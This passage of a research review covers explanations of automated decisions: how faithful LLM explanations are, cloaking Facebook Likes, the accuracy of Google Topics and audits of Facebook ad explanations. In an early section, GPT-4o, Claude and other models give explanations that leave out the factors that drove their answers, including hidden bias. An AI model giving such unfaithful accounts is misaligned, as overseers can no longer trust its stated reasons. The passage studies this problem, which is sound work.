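P(a) is the probability of answer a to the original question, and P′(a) is its probability after the edit. The sum runs over all possible answers and is zero if the edit doesn't change their probabilities. For the nursing question, the edit changes the probabilities of the two answers from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

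Because fifty responses give only a rough estimate, the researchers use a statistical model that assumes similar concepts, such as gender and race, have effects of similar size across a set of questions.

They also measure how often the model's explanations state or imply that each concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects on the answer and these rates. It is high if the explanations mostly mention concepts that matter, and negative if they tend to mention the ones that matter least.

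| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions of each kind, so the estimates are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's score of 0.75 has a 90% range from 0.42 to 1.00, and the table doesn't establish which model is the most faithful. All three models are now old.

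Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question that describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mentions of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never mentioned it. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the model avoid a choice when a question mentions social identity.

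Hiding that reason is less worrying than hiding a prejudice, but the faithfulness score doesn't distinguish between them. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on these questions, yet its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival was the concept with the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32). Claude's explanations all mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07, but never her mental state.

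The method depends on edits that leave no clues to the information they remove. If a text gives both a person's age and the year they left school, removing the age changes the model's answer little because the model can infer the age from the year. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

Newer work deals with this in different ways. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks each edit before using it. If an edit is meant to change a papaya from soft to firm, a language model confirms that the new text describes a firm papaya of the same colour. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept explanations of language models, lets a change spread to whatever depends on it, according to an explicit map of causes. If a candidate is made older, for example, they might also gain years of experience. This makes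 the texts more realistic but changes what is measured, because the effect of age now includes the effect of the added experience.

A reviewer may also fail to think of the concept that matters. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for such concepts. Language models propose concepts that might influence a decision, and the system tests them with controlled changes to the input. The system then reports the concepts that change the outcome significantly but rarely appear as justifications in the model's written reasoning. One example is a hidden bias in how Claude Sonnet 4 decided on loan applications.

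*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. It edits the objects that an explanation mentions and asks the question again. Four models each averaged between 0.44 and 0.51 on its yes-or-no measure of faithfulness, so these explanations also seem to have serious gaps. But an unchanged answer doesn't always prove an explanation wrong, because another object in the picture may support the same answer.

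### Changing a concept instead of copying the output

Fidelity only compares outputs, so it can give little evidence that a model uses the named concepts. Schmalwasser's results show that a model can get every answer right from concept scores that don't match their names. An intervention changes the concept and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with much more weight on predicting the diagnosis than on predicting the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly. Correct values should have reduced the error, so the scores must have represented something other than the concepts they were named after. They conclude that a model's accuracy on the task and on the concepts isn't enough to predict how it will respond to corrections.

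*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also sets concepts to false values. If a model's predictions depend on its concepts, correct values should improve the predictions and false values should make them worse. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both. The paper acknowledges that a strong response could instead be due to the bottleneck having more capacity.

These tests show how the model uses a concept, not what the concept causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses swelling to predict arthritis. Changing the swelling score changes the prediction, but making someone's knee swell wouldn't give them arthritis.

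Interventions are easier with browsing data, because an analyst can delete visits. A rule based on visits to beauty sites matched an ad model's decisions, although the model didn't use those visits. Deleting them would reveal this, because no decision would change.

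## Simulation: hiding single pages or whole categories to stop an inference

A counterfactual explanation can also serve as advice. If a model would not have selected a user had two particular Likes been missing, the user can avoid selection by hiding those two. Whether this still works months later depends on what else the user likes in the meantime and on whether they hid single pages or whole categories.

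### How few Likes a user has to hide

Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, proposed a "cloaking device", with which the platform shows users the smallest set of Likes that led to an inference and users can tell it to ignore those Likes from then on. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015) explained in a longer working paper with the same title that the Likes stay on the user's profile, so friends can still see them.

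The team tested the idea on 164,883 American Facebook users and 23 characteristics, including religion, drug use and sexual orientation. It assumed that a firm targets the 10% of users with the highest scores for a characteristic. Getting one of these users below the cutoff meant hiding 7.5 Likes on average, or about 2% to 3% of a user's Likes. The averages ranged from three Likes for "is lesbian" to 14 for "is single".

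False inferences were usually easier to stop. Users had to hide 5.6 Likes on average to stop a false inference, compared with 9.9 for a true one. The gap was largest for "is Muslim", where Muslims had to hide 28 Likes and users wrongly inferred to be Muslim had to hide three. An inference counted as stopped once the user's score left the top 10%, but a user just below that cutoff can still have a much higher score than most people.

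The 2015 paper also reassigned Likes to users at random, keeping each page as popular as before. Hiding fewer than two Likes was then enough to stop the inference for all but three of the characteristics. Real users have to hide more because someone who likes one revealing page tends to like others.

### How a firm can make hiding harder

A firm can exploit these relationships through its choice of model. Suppose the same people like five pages, which together provide evidence worth 1.0 points. A logistic regression can give each page a weight of 0.2. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, treats every page as independent evidence and gives each the full 1.0, so it counts the same evidence five times. If the cutoff is 0.9 in both models, a user with all five Likes has to hide one page to fall below it with logistic regression, but all five with naive Bayes.

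With naive Bayes, the average number of Likes users had to hide to stop an inference rose from 7.5 to 51, and for "is female" it rose from 10 to 321. A firm would lose little by switching, because naive Bayes was on average only about 5% worse at ranking people with a characteristic above people without it, excluding "is female". A firm could therefore offer users full control and true explanations, and still make the control too laborious to use.

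### What happens when users like new pages

Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, tested how long hiding keeps working. They used data on 220,489 US Facebook users and models that predicted gender, sexual orientation and political party. This time the firm targeted users with the top 5% of scores.

The team withheld a random half of each user's Likes and trained the models on the rest. It then computed a counterfactual explanation for each selected user, averaging two to eight Likes depending on the inference. One strategy hid only the pages in the explanation. The other also hid every page in the same groups. There were 50 of these groups, derived from the data, each made up of pages that tend to share an audience. The team then gradually restored the withheld Likes to simulate users liking new pages, and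 the second strategy automatically hid any restored page that belonged to a hidden group.

Among users the model classified as male, hiding single pages still worked for 57.6% after their Likes grew by 10%, but for only 21.5% after their Likes doubled. Hiding whole groups still worked for 86.6%. These percentages exclude users who would have dropped out of the top 5% anyway. The results were similar for women, Democrats and Republicans. For the "lesbian" classification, hiding single pages kept working longer, so hiding groups had less of an advantage.

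### John's Likes

Goethals and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user they call John, whom the model selects as a Republican. According to the explanation, he would not have been selected without his Likes for "Conservative" and the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A. "Conservative" belongs to a group about right-wing politics, along with Sarah Palin and Fox News. Chick-fil-A belongs to a group of mostly Christian pages, such as "The Bible" and several Christian bands.

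| John's Likes | What he hides | Score | Cutoff | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Nothing | 0.161 | 0.148 | Yes |
| 88 | The two pages | 0.140 | 0.148 | No |
| 88 | Both groups (16 pages) | 0.120 | 0.148 | No |
| 175 | Nothing | 0.260 | 0.194 | Yes |
| 175 | The two pages | 0.225 | 0.194 | Yes |
| 175 | Both groups | 0.126 | 0.194 | No |

The cutoff rises because all users gain Likes, which changes the scores of the top 5%. John's new Likes include Sarah Palin, "Tea Party Patriots" and "Pro-Life Rocks". These bring him back above the cutoff if he has hidden only the two original pages, but not if he has hidden the groups, because then the model doesn't receive the new Likes.

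The two-page explanation correctly showed John how to change the decision that day. But a smallest explanation includes only enough pages to move the score across the cutoff, so hiding them left him only 0.008 below it. The explanation also did not cover similar pages he might like later.

Another test helps separate these two weaknesses. Goethals and colleagues had users hide enough single pages to leave the top 10% rather than the top 5%. The extra margin helped at first, but protection still faded quickly as users liked more pages. Covering future pages therefore seems to matter more than starting with a lower score.

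The smallest true explanation of one decision can thus be a poor guide to later ones. The two groups explain the first decision less precisely, because 14 of the 16 hidden pages didn't need to be hidden. But they are more useful as advice, because they roughly predict what John will like next.

### Why Facebook's own categories did worse

Facebook had already assigned each page to a category, such as "Public Figure" or "Musician/Band". Goethals and colleagues repeated the test with these categories and found that hiding them protected users less than hiding the data-driven groups, even though it hid more pages on average. So the advantage of the data-driven groups can't come simply from hiding more pages.

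Facebook's categories, like the hand-made film categories in the benchmark, are based on content rather than audience, which probably explains the result. Hiding "Public Figure" would remove politicians from both parties and many people unconnected to politics. It would leave a conservative organisation or a Christian band visible if Facebook had filed it elsewhere. Chick-fil-A's audience placed it with Christian bands, where few people sorting pages by subject would put it. The drawback of grouping by audience is that John might not expect a group called "Christianity" to include a restaurant.

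### What users give up

Hiding groups removes many more pages. With all his Likes restored, John has 173 left after hiding the two pages but 149 after hiding the groups. (The paper also says that the groups hide 29 of his new pages, which can't be right if only 26 of his 175 Likes are hidden in total.)

The hidden Likes might have been useful for recommendations that John wants. To measure this side effect, the team predicted five personality traits, such as extraversion and openness, from the remaining Likes. The predictions got worse under both strategies, and more so on average when users hid groups. Hiding gender worsened the predictions most, followed by hiding political party. Most of the losses were fairly small, but the study couldn't show how much they would matter to users.

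For a very small number of users classified as lesbian, hiding single pages stopped the inference but hiding the groups did not, even before the users gained any new Likes. This is probably because the groups also contained pages with negative weights, so hiding them removed evidence against the classification.

The simulation probably makes the groups look more reliable than they would be in practice. The data had no dates, so the "new" Likes were a random half of each user's existing ones, which is realistic only if people's tastes stay the same. Someone who takes up a new interest may like revealing pages outside the hidden groups. The simulated users also hid pages only once, although a platform could offer a fresh explanation whenever an inference returned. No real person chose what to hide, so the study doesn't show whether people would accept hiding this many pages or understand what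 each group contained.

### When the model changes too

Research on loan decisions has found similar problems with advice such as "you would get the loan if your income were higher". De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that following such advice can take years, for example if it requires a degree. They prove that adding a fixed safety margin is not enough, because some trend in the data will eventually overtake it. Asking for new advice doesn't help either, since that also takes time to follow. Hiding Likes is easier because it takes effect immediately.

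Lenders also replace their models. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested eight methods of generating counterfactual advice on four data sets, one of them about home-equity loans. They kept the advice fixed and changed the model in eight ways, such as retraining it on slightly different data. The method that made the smallest changes to the input never produced the longest-lasting advice. On breast cancer data, 94% of that method's results still worked after small random changes to the model's weights, but only 11% did after the team retrained the same network on the same data from a different random starting point.

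Larger changes didn't guarantee that advice would last. One simple method, which pointed people to the nearest example with a good outcome, required changes as large as the more robust methods did, but on three of the four data sets its advice was 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to last. Similarly, hiding Facebook's categories removed more pages but protected users less.

Advice can also fail because many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that their actions change the training data for the next model, which may then no longer use the feature they changed. In its experiments, ordinary counterfactual advice often failed this way because it targeted features that don't cause the outcome. Advice on improving the outcome itself, such as a person's ability to repay a loan, failed much less often.

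Liking Chick-fil-A doesn't make anyone a Republican, so if many Republicans cloaked the page and the platform also removed it from the training data, a new model might rely on other pages instead. Chen and colleagues avoided this complication by assuming that the model stays fixed.

### Can people choose what to hide by themselves?

Several studies suggest that people can't guess which information gives them away, so they might need explanations. In *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022) showed 1,143 Twitter users words and accounts that a model strongly associated with being for or against something. Participants identified the correct side only 33% of the time for feminism, 39% for Hillary Clinton and 50% for atheism.

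Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, asked people to choose changes that might hide a fact from a model. In one task, participants chose three of eight words to replace in a review to try to stop a model from inferring the reviewer's gender. People did about as well as random choice, and an algorithm did much better.

Language models make the problem harder because they can draw inferences from ordinary sentences. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 people rewrote short texts to stop a language model from inferring a personal detail, and 28% of their rewrites succeeded, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In a sample of the human rewrites, replacing a specific term with a more general one worked in 67% of cases and paraphrasing in 37%. The sample was chosen to include many successful rewrites, so the comparison between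 strategies is more informative than the percentages.

A more general term stops an inference only if it removes the clue. Changing "MBA" to "degree" hid which degree the writer had. But when an automatic tool changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married.

Real platforms already offer some category-based controls. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, recruited 201 Facebook users and asked 74 of them to choose "See less" for ads about parenting or weight control. Over the next week or so, the share of ads on these topics didn't fall significantly compared with the control group. Each person shared at most 22 ads, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The setting stops advertisers from targeting a user by a named interest, but Meta's system can also choose an audience from people's past behaviour. Cloaking would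 remove the behavioural data from the model's input, but only the platform can do that.

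## Measurements: how accurately websites are sorted into categories

Every explanation that uses website categories relies on a mapping from sites to categories, and real mappings contain many errors. For example, the explanation "You visit sports sites" is false if it is based on a site that sells sports cars, which a program filed under sport.

### How a site gets its category

The best-known list of categories in advertising is the content taxonomy of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association. It is a tree, with broad categories such as "Sports" at the first level and narrower ones such as "Soccer" below them.

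People can place sites in such a tree by hand. Volunteers for the web directory Curlie have labelled more than 3.5 million web addresses, according to *Who's Tracking Sensitive Domains?* (Iordanou, Smaragdakis and Laoutaris, 2019). Hand-made lists work well for established sites, but people can't add new sites as fast as they appear.

A program can instead compare the words on a page with those on pages that people have labelled. This uses more evidence than any other automatic method, but the program has to download every page, and one page may not represent the whole site. For example, Iordanou and colleagues describe a university whose front page is unrelated to health, although its medical school has a page about cancer treatment.

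The third option is to look only at the site's address. This is fast and doesn't require a download, but many addresses reveal little about what a site contains.

### Google Topics, step by step

Google's Topics system sorted websites into categories within the Chrome browser, using a hand-made list and a classifier that read only the site's name. The browser gave advertisers only the categories. Google designed Topics to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on different sites. The trade publication AdExchanger reported that the first list of topics would draw on the IAB taxonomy and Google's own audience categories.

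When a user visited a site that took part in the system, the browser first looked for the site's name in the hand-made list. If the name wasn't there, the classifier scored each topic using the name alone, and the browser kept up to three topics. The classifier was a version of BERT, an early language model. A newer language model might also have learned facts about well-known sites, but for an obscure site it would still have only the few characters in the name to use.

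At the end of each week, the browser picked the user's five most frequent topics. A user with little browsing history might not have five. In a demonstration in Google's developer guide, visits to two sites about cats produced the topics "Pets" and "Cats", and the browser filled the other three places at random.

An advertising company with code on a page could then ask for the user's topics. It received up to three, one for each of the previous three weeks, in random order. The browser normally drew each one from that week's top five, but 5% of the time it used a random topic from the whole list, so nobody could be sure that a particular topic was real. A set of three had about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of containing at least one random topic.

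Another restriction was that a company could receive a real topic only if it had encountered the user on a site with that topic in the previous three weeks. The company received a number that stood for a topic such as "Country Music", without the name of any site. Categories were therefore an input to advertising here, as well as a way of explaining it.

### Testing the classifier

Google released the classifier with Chrome but did not publish its accuracy. In *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)*, Beugin and McDaniel (2023) measured that accuracy in three ways, using the first version of the system, which had 349 topics.

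The first test used the 9,254 sites that Google had labelled by hand. With Chrome's normal settings, the classifier found at least one correct topic for 63% of the sites and exactly the right set for 34%. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because Google also uses the hand-made labels to train the classifier, according to the company's later documentation.

A test on other sites used a random sample of 385 from the million most visited, excluding those on Google's list. Three people compared the classifier's top topic for each site with the site's description of itself. A topic counted as valid if at least one of them thought it was related, and 56% passed, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The classifier's mistakes were therefore much more common than the 5% of topics that are deliberately random.

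The third test covered far more sites. Beugin and McDaniel used categories from the internet company Cloudflare as the reference, because Cloudflare combines several sources of data and lets people report mistakes. They matched each of Google's topics to every one of Cloudflare's 150 categories that it could fit, then counted how often the two systems shared at least one topic.

| Sites, by popularity | Sites compared | At least one topic in common |
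|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 423 | 81% |
| Top 10,000 | 3,880 | 76% |
| Top 100,000 | 35,466 | 63% |
| Top million | 347,686 | 57% |

Cloudflare had usable categories for only about a third of the million sites. Its labels can also be wrong, so the last column shows agreement with Cloudflare rather than accuracy. This measure is generous because one shared topic counts as agreement even if the other topics are wrong.

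But people visit some of these sites more often than others. The top 10,000 sites receive about 70% of web traffic and the top million about 95%, according to research that Beugin and McDaniel cite. If the two systems agree on 76% of the top 10,000 sites and 57% of the rest of the top million, then about 71% of visits to the top million are to sites on which they agree. This assumes that the sites Cloudflare had categorised are typical of the others.

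Beugin and McDaniel conclude that the classifier had "moderate utility" for targeted advertising. They expect a profile based on many visits to be more accurate than the label of any single site.

They also showed that a site's name could easily mislead the classifier. They took the 10,000 most visited sites and added one word at a time to the front of each address, as in "batman.example.org". For each topic, they used the word that the classifier associated with it most strongly, such as "batman" for "Comics". Nearly every added word changed the site's classification in some way. For half of the sites, more than 114 of the 350 words produced the intended topic. A site's owner could therefore choose many of its topics without changing the page.

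### The end of Topics

In November 2023, after this evaluation, Google announced a better classifier and a hand-made list of 50,000 sites, up from 10,000. The new list of topics had around 469 entries, according to Google's *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox*. The accuracy figures above don't apply to this later version, which probably did better.

But Google then decided to keep third-party cookies, which removed the main reason for advertisers to switch. In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire Topics and several related tools because of their low adoption and feedback about their expected value (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Chrome engineer Xiao (2025) added in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that other browsers had shown no interest in Topics. At that point, 13% of page loads in Chrome used it, mostly because a few advertising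 companies had code on many sites.

In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites every week for six months and found that use of most of these tools was already falling before the announcement.

Google deprecated Topics in Chrome 144, at the start of 2026. By June 2026, Topics' share of page loads had dropped to 4.9%, and Xiao proposed removing it in stages between Chrome 150 and Chrome 152. The release notes in Google's *Chrome 152* (2026) and Google's *Chrome 153* (2026) list the removal of several related tools but not of Topics, so it may not have been fully removed by September. Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default, so advertisers can use them to collect individual site visits, and any categories in their explanations may have to come from a separate mapping of sites to categories.

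### Why finer categories are more often wrong

A study of a system called Zorro measured accuracy at two levels of the IAB taxonomy. On Wikipedia pages, its classifier chose the right category 67% of the time at the coarse level and 53% at the fine level. A drop is unavoidable in a tree, because a page that is in the wrong branch can't be in the right twig:

P(fine right) = P(coarse right) × P(fine right, given coarse right)

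In Zorro's figures, the classifier's accuracy was 0.67 on broad categories and 0.53 on their subdivisions. When it found the right broad category, it therefore chose the right subdivision about 79% of the time (0.53 / 0.67). Most of the wrong subdivisions came from choosing the wrong broad category.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 57% for Topics, which was measured on real websites and included partial matches. A Wikipedia page has plenty of text about one subject, so it should be easier to classify than a typical commercial site.

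Fine categories also have fewer examples to learn from. In the test on Google's hand-labelled sites, the Topics classifier was 55% accurate when Beugin and McDaniel let it return as many topics as the hand-made label had. When they gave every topic equal weight, accuracy fell to 24%. The classifier did much better on common topics than on rare ones, and narrow topics tend to be rare.

Yet rare topics are more informative. The classifier gave "Arts & Entertainment" to 187,278 of the million most visited sites, so a visit to one of them reveals very little about a person. The median topic applied to only 66 sites. Google's *Topics API for Web* gives the example of "Soul & R&B", a narrower topic in the same branch, which would be much more useful to a concert promoter. Google changed how the browser chose the weekly top five topics after feedback, evidently from advertisers, that topics such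 as "News" were often of little use for choosing ads.

A more detailed list of topics also reduces privacy. Google kept the list short to make it harder to identify people by their combination of topics, but even 349 topics may have been too many. In a simulation of 250,000 users whose interests stayed the same, Beugin and McDaniel found that two companies that pooled their data from two sites could uniquely match 57% of the users after 15 weeks.

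### From wrong labels to a wrong profile

This example illustrates how much errors on single sites matter once a program adds them up. Suppose two users each visit 50 sites. The first visits ten sites about football, while the second visits none about sport. Suppose also that a classifier has Zorro's accuracy at each level, and that its errors are spread evenly across the 20 wrong categories at the coarse level and the 300 at the fine level.

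| | Coarse category: "Sports" | Fine category: "Football" |
|---|---|---|
| First user's ten football sites with the right label | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| First user's share for the category (true share: 20%) | 15% | 11% |
| Wrong labels among the first user's 50 sites | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Chance that the second user gets this label at least once | 56% | 8% |

At the coarse level, the classifier correctly labels 6.7 of the first user's 50 sites as sport and wrongly labels about 0.7 others as sport, for a total of 7.4, or 15%. A rule such as "more than 18% of this person's sites are sports sites" would miss this user, although it is true of them.

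The last row shows a bigger problem for simple explanations. More than half of the people who never visit a sports site would still have one in their profile, so "you visit sports sites" is unreliable if a single site is enough to trigger it. Requiring at least five such sites would reduce the chance of a false statement about the second user to about one in 700. The fine category produces more errors in total but does better here, because its errors are spread over many more labels, which makes any particular false label less likely.

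This calculation supports Beugin and McDaniel's expectation that errors shrink when a profile combines many visits, but only because it assumes that the errors are independent. A classifier that sorts sites by name is likely to make the same mistake on similar names. Many football clubs are named after cities, for example, and a classifier might file all ten of the first user's football sites under "Travel". The profile would then show a strong interest in travel and none in sport, and more visits to club sites would strengthen the error.

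### Sensitive sites

Mistakes matter most when a category reveals something private. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to certain kinds of data, including data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Iordanou and colleagues wanted to find sites on these subjects automatically, but the usual categories were too broad. In commercial classification systems, the "Health" category included sites about sport and healthy food as well as sites about sexually transmitted diseases.

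They solved this by using the subdivisions of "Health" in the Curlie directory. They kept six of the 47, including "Mental Health" and "Addictions", and dropped others such as "Education" and "Employment". The choice took less than five minutes and gave them 7,144 labelled pages. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier for all five subjects and tested it with different inputs, such as the words on each page. Fine categories are harder to assign, but a coarse one can be useless even when every label is correct, because "you visit health sites" could describe either a runner or a patient.

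Sensitive categories are difficult for any classifier because few sites belong to them. Suppose that one site in 100 is about a medical condition, and that a classifier detects 90% of these but also flags 2% of all other sites. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags 90 correctly and 198 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the sites it flags are not about a medical condition. Explanations based on these labels would often wrongly state that a person had been reading about an illness.

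Google avoided the problem by leaving sensitive subjects out of Topics. Of the 9,254 sites it labelled by hand, 1,344 had no topic, probably in most cases because their content was sensitive. Someone who spent a week reading about a cancer diagnosis and one evening on a country music site might therefore appear in the system only as a music fan.

Such a list protects users when it limits what advertisers receive, but harms them when a company uses it only to word its explanations. This is because a model trained on individual sites may respond to visits to a cancer forum, and the list has no category for explaining that to the user. Companies can collect data on such visits. Iordanou and colleagues found a median of ten third-party trackers on sensitive health sites, compared with 17 on popular sites in general.

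## Audits: the reasons advertising platforms give, checked against how ads were targeted

Facebook and other large platforms attach a link such as "Why am I seeing this ad?" to each ad. Most of the reasons shown through these links are categories, such as an age range, a region or an interest. Outsiders can't inspect the models that choose the ads, but they can buy ads, set the targeting and compare it with the reasons users receive.

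### Three steps behind every ad

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) divides the delivery of a Facebook ad into three steps: inference, audience selection and matching.

During inference, the platform maps low-level features, such as the pages a user has liked and the sites they have visited, to high-level ones, such as the attributes "Motherhood" and "New mover". This mapping can contain the same kinds of errors as a list of website categories.

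During audience selection, the advertiser combines attributes to describe the people it wants to reach, or uploads a list of its customers. It also sets a bid.

During matching, an auction and a ranking model choose among the ads that the user is eligible to see. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), for example, says that ChatGPT's ads go through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the standard version of this auction, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score. A shoe shop that bids €2 with a relevance of 0.3 scores 0.6 and beats a magazine that bids €1 with a relevance of 0.5. The shop pays €1.67 (0.5 / 0.3), just enough to match the magazine's score. If the shop had bid only €1.50, the same user with the same interests would have seen the magazine's ad.

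In 2018, Facebook's explanations of individual ads covered how advertisers selected their audiences, and a separate settings page covered Facebook's inferences about users. Neither covered matching, which is how Facebook chose among the ads a user was eligible to see. For example, the reason "this advertiser wants to reach people interested in fashion" explained only why a user was eligible for an ad.

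### Test ads with known targeting

Andreou and colleagues asked 35 people, mostly co-workers and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and the reasons given for them. The extension collected 26,173 different ads. These records couldn't show whether the reasons were right, because only the advertisers knew which targeting criteria they had selected.

The team therefore became an advertiser and created 135 campaigns with harmless holiday ads for Saarbrücken and Nice. It targeted attributes that its volunteers had and usually bid more than three times the price Facebook suggested. Of these campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, which gave the team 254 explanations to compare with the targeting it had chosen.

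Most explanations had two parts. The main part named "one reason" for the ad, and a second part listed "other reasons" that might apply, always age, gender and location. The team checked the explanations for five properties:

| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation names only attributes that the advertiser used. | Failed: some "other reasons" were never part of the targeting. |
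| Completeness | It names every attribute that the advertiser used and the user has. | Failed: the main part never named more than one. |
| Personalisation | Users who match the audience in different ways get different explanations. | Passed |
| Consistency | Users who match in the same way get the same explanation. | No failures found |
| Determinism | A user always gets the same explanation for the same targeting. | Failed for 3% of the ads that a user saw more than once |

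The failures of correctness all concerned location. The team chose no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation for those campaigns suggested that the advertiser might want people in a particular place, always the place where the user was. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook said only that the reason "may" apply. They don't think Facebook intended to mislead anyone.

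The explanations were incomplete in a consistent way. In 23 campaigns that combined two attributes of the same type, all 52 explanations named the more common one. The explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games. When the attributes were of different types, Facebook named a demographic attribute if there was one, then an interest, then membership of a customer list, and finally a behaviour. It never named an attribute that the advertiser had used to exclude people.

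The volunteers weren't typical Facebook users, but one counterexample is enough to prove that explanations aren't always complete. The sample matters more for the rule about common attributes, which the team inferred from a limited number of combinations.

### How a true reason can hide a sensitive one

Suppose a lender wants to reach the 1% of users who are interested in debt relief. It adds a second condition, an interest in music, which 90% of users share. If the two interests are unrelated, the ad can still reach 90% of the people the lender wanted, but the reason shown to users is now their interest in music. Andreou and colleagues warn that advertisers could use this trick to disguise discriminatory or intrusive targeting.

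A counterfactual explanation wouldn't expose the trick. The lender required an interest in both music and debt relief, so "Had you not been interested in music, you would not have been eligible for this ad" is true, and so is the same sentence about debt relief. The sentence about debt relief tells the user more, because that requirement excludes 99% of all users, while the music requirement excludes only a tenth. Andreou and colleagues suggest that a short explanation could put rare attributes first for this reason, or could put sensitive ones first.

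Facebook's order of types had a similar effect. Behaviours, which then included purchases and credit card use, came last. Andreou and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often considered behaviours more sensitive than demographic facts. For attributes bought from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, the explanation named the broker but not the attribute. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes Facebook offered for US users, including income and net worth.

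The settings page had a different weakness: it left out all the brokers' data and kept no history, even though about 4% of the 247 attributes it listed for the average volunteer changed each day. Andreou and colleagues judged the page by its specificity (whether it identified the exact actions behind an attribute), its correctness, and two kinds of completeness (whether it showed everything advertisers could currently use, and whether it also showed what they could have used in the past).

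Of the 9,929 explanations on the page, 97% were too vague to act on. A typical one said that a user had an interest because they had "liked a page related to" it, without naming the page. Someone who wanted to undo the Like that had put "fashion" in their profile couldn't find out which Like it was. In a small test of correctness, a new account liked 22 pages about politics and television, and Facebook derived 27 interests from them. The team found no false statements in this test.

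### When advertisers stop choosing interests

Facebook has rewritten its explanations several times since then. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) followed the changes through 38,011 explanations that German users received between September 2017 and March 2025. The early ones mostly repeated the advertiser's choices, such as "people aged 25–40 living in Berlin". From 2019 they mentioned more kinds of behaviour, such as watching a video. Since a redesign in 2023, Meta has separated the advertiser's choices from its own inferences, which it presents as topics, such as travel if the user has interacted with travel ads. The redesign made it clearer who had decided what, but explanations lost details such as employer and education and no longer specified where the data came from.

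Search Engine Land's *Meta aims to increase transparency in ad targeting for Facebook and Instagram* reported that the 2023 update was meant to tell users about Meta's use of machine learning. According to Castleman and Korolova, the activities listed in the new explanations come from machine-learning models similar to those that help deliver the ads. If so, the explanations of one model's decisions come from another model, and users can't check how often the two agree.

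Advertisers now leave more of the targeting to the platforms. With Meta's Advantage+ tools, an advertiser no longer has to specify interests, because the system finds an audience from people's past purchases, browsing and reactions to ads. This leaves few advertiser choices for an explanation to list.

Castleman and Korolova looked for signs of this in the 3,868 ads their participants shared in early 2024. They picked out ads for products or services available only in one area, such as local events or houses for sale. A good explanation for such an ad should mention the area or something the user had done. But 67% of the explanations for these ads gave only generic facts, such as that the user was an adult in the United States. They couldn't tell which ads used Advantage+, so its role remains a plausible guess.

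Australian data show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature* (Angus, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) used the Australian Ad Observatory, to which 1,817 volunteers had donated more than 760,000 sightings of Facebook ads by February 2023. The reasons Facebook gave most often were age, gender and location. It gave only these reasons in about 40% of the sightings, and in another 27% it also gave interests.

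Facebook told one user that they were seeing an ad for a performing arts centre in Brisbane because the advertiser wanted to reach adults in Australia. Facebook probably did not show the ad evenly across the country. Either the advertiser chose a narrower audience that the explanation left out, or Facebook's system narrowed the audience during matching. In both cases, the stated reason can be true and still omit what led Facebook to show this user the ad.

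Angus and colleagues also mapped which interests appear together. They argue that clusters of interests can stand in for race, sexuality, gender or class, even if no advertiser selects those groups. An explanation that names a harmless interest wouldn't reveal this.

### What users read in 2025 and 2026

Benzaamia and colleagues also compared four platforms using 3,500 explanations from each, collected in Germany between September 2024 and March 2025. They called an explanation precise if it gave a value, such as "aged 18–24", and broad if it gave only a type of reason, such as "your age".

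| Platform | Precise explanations | Who chose the criteria, according to the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 98.6% | The interface separates the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences. |
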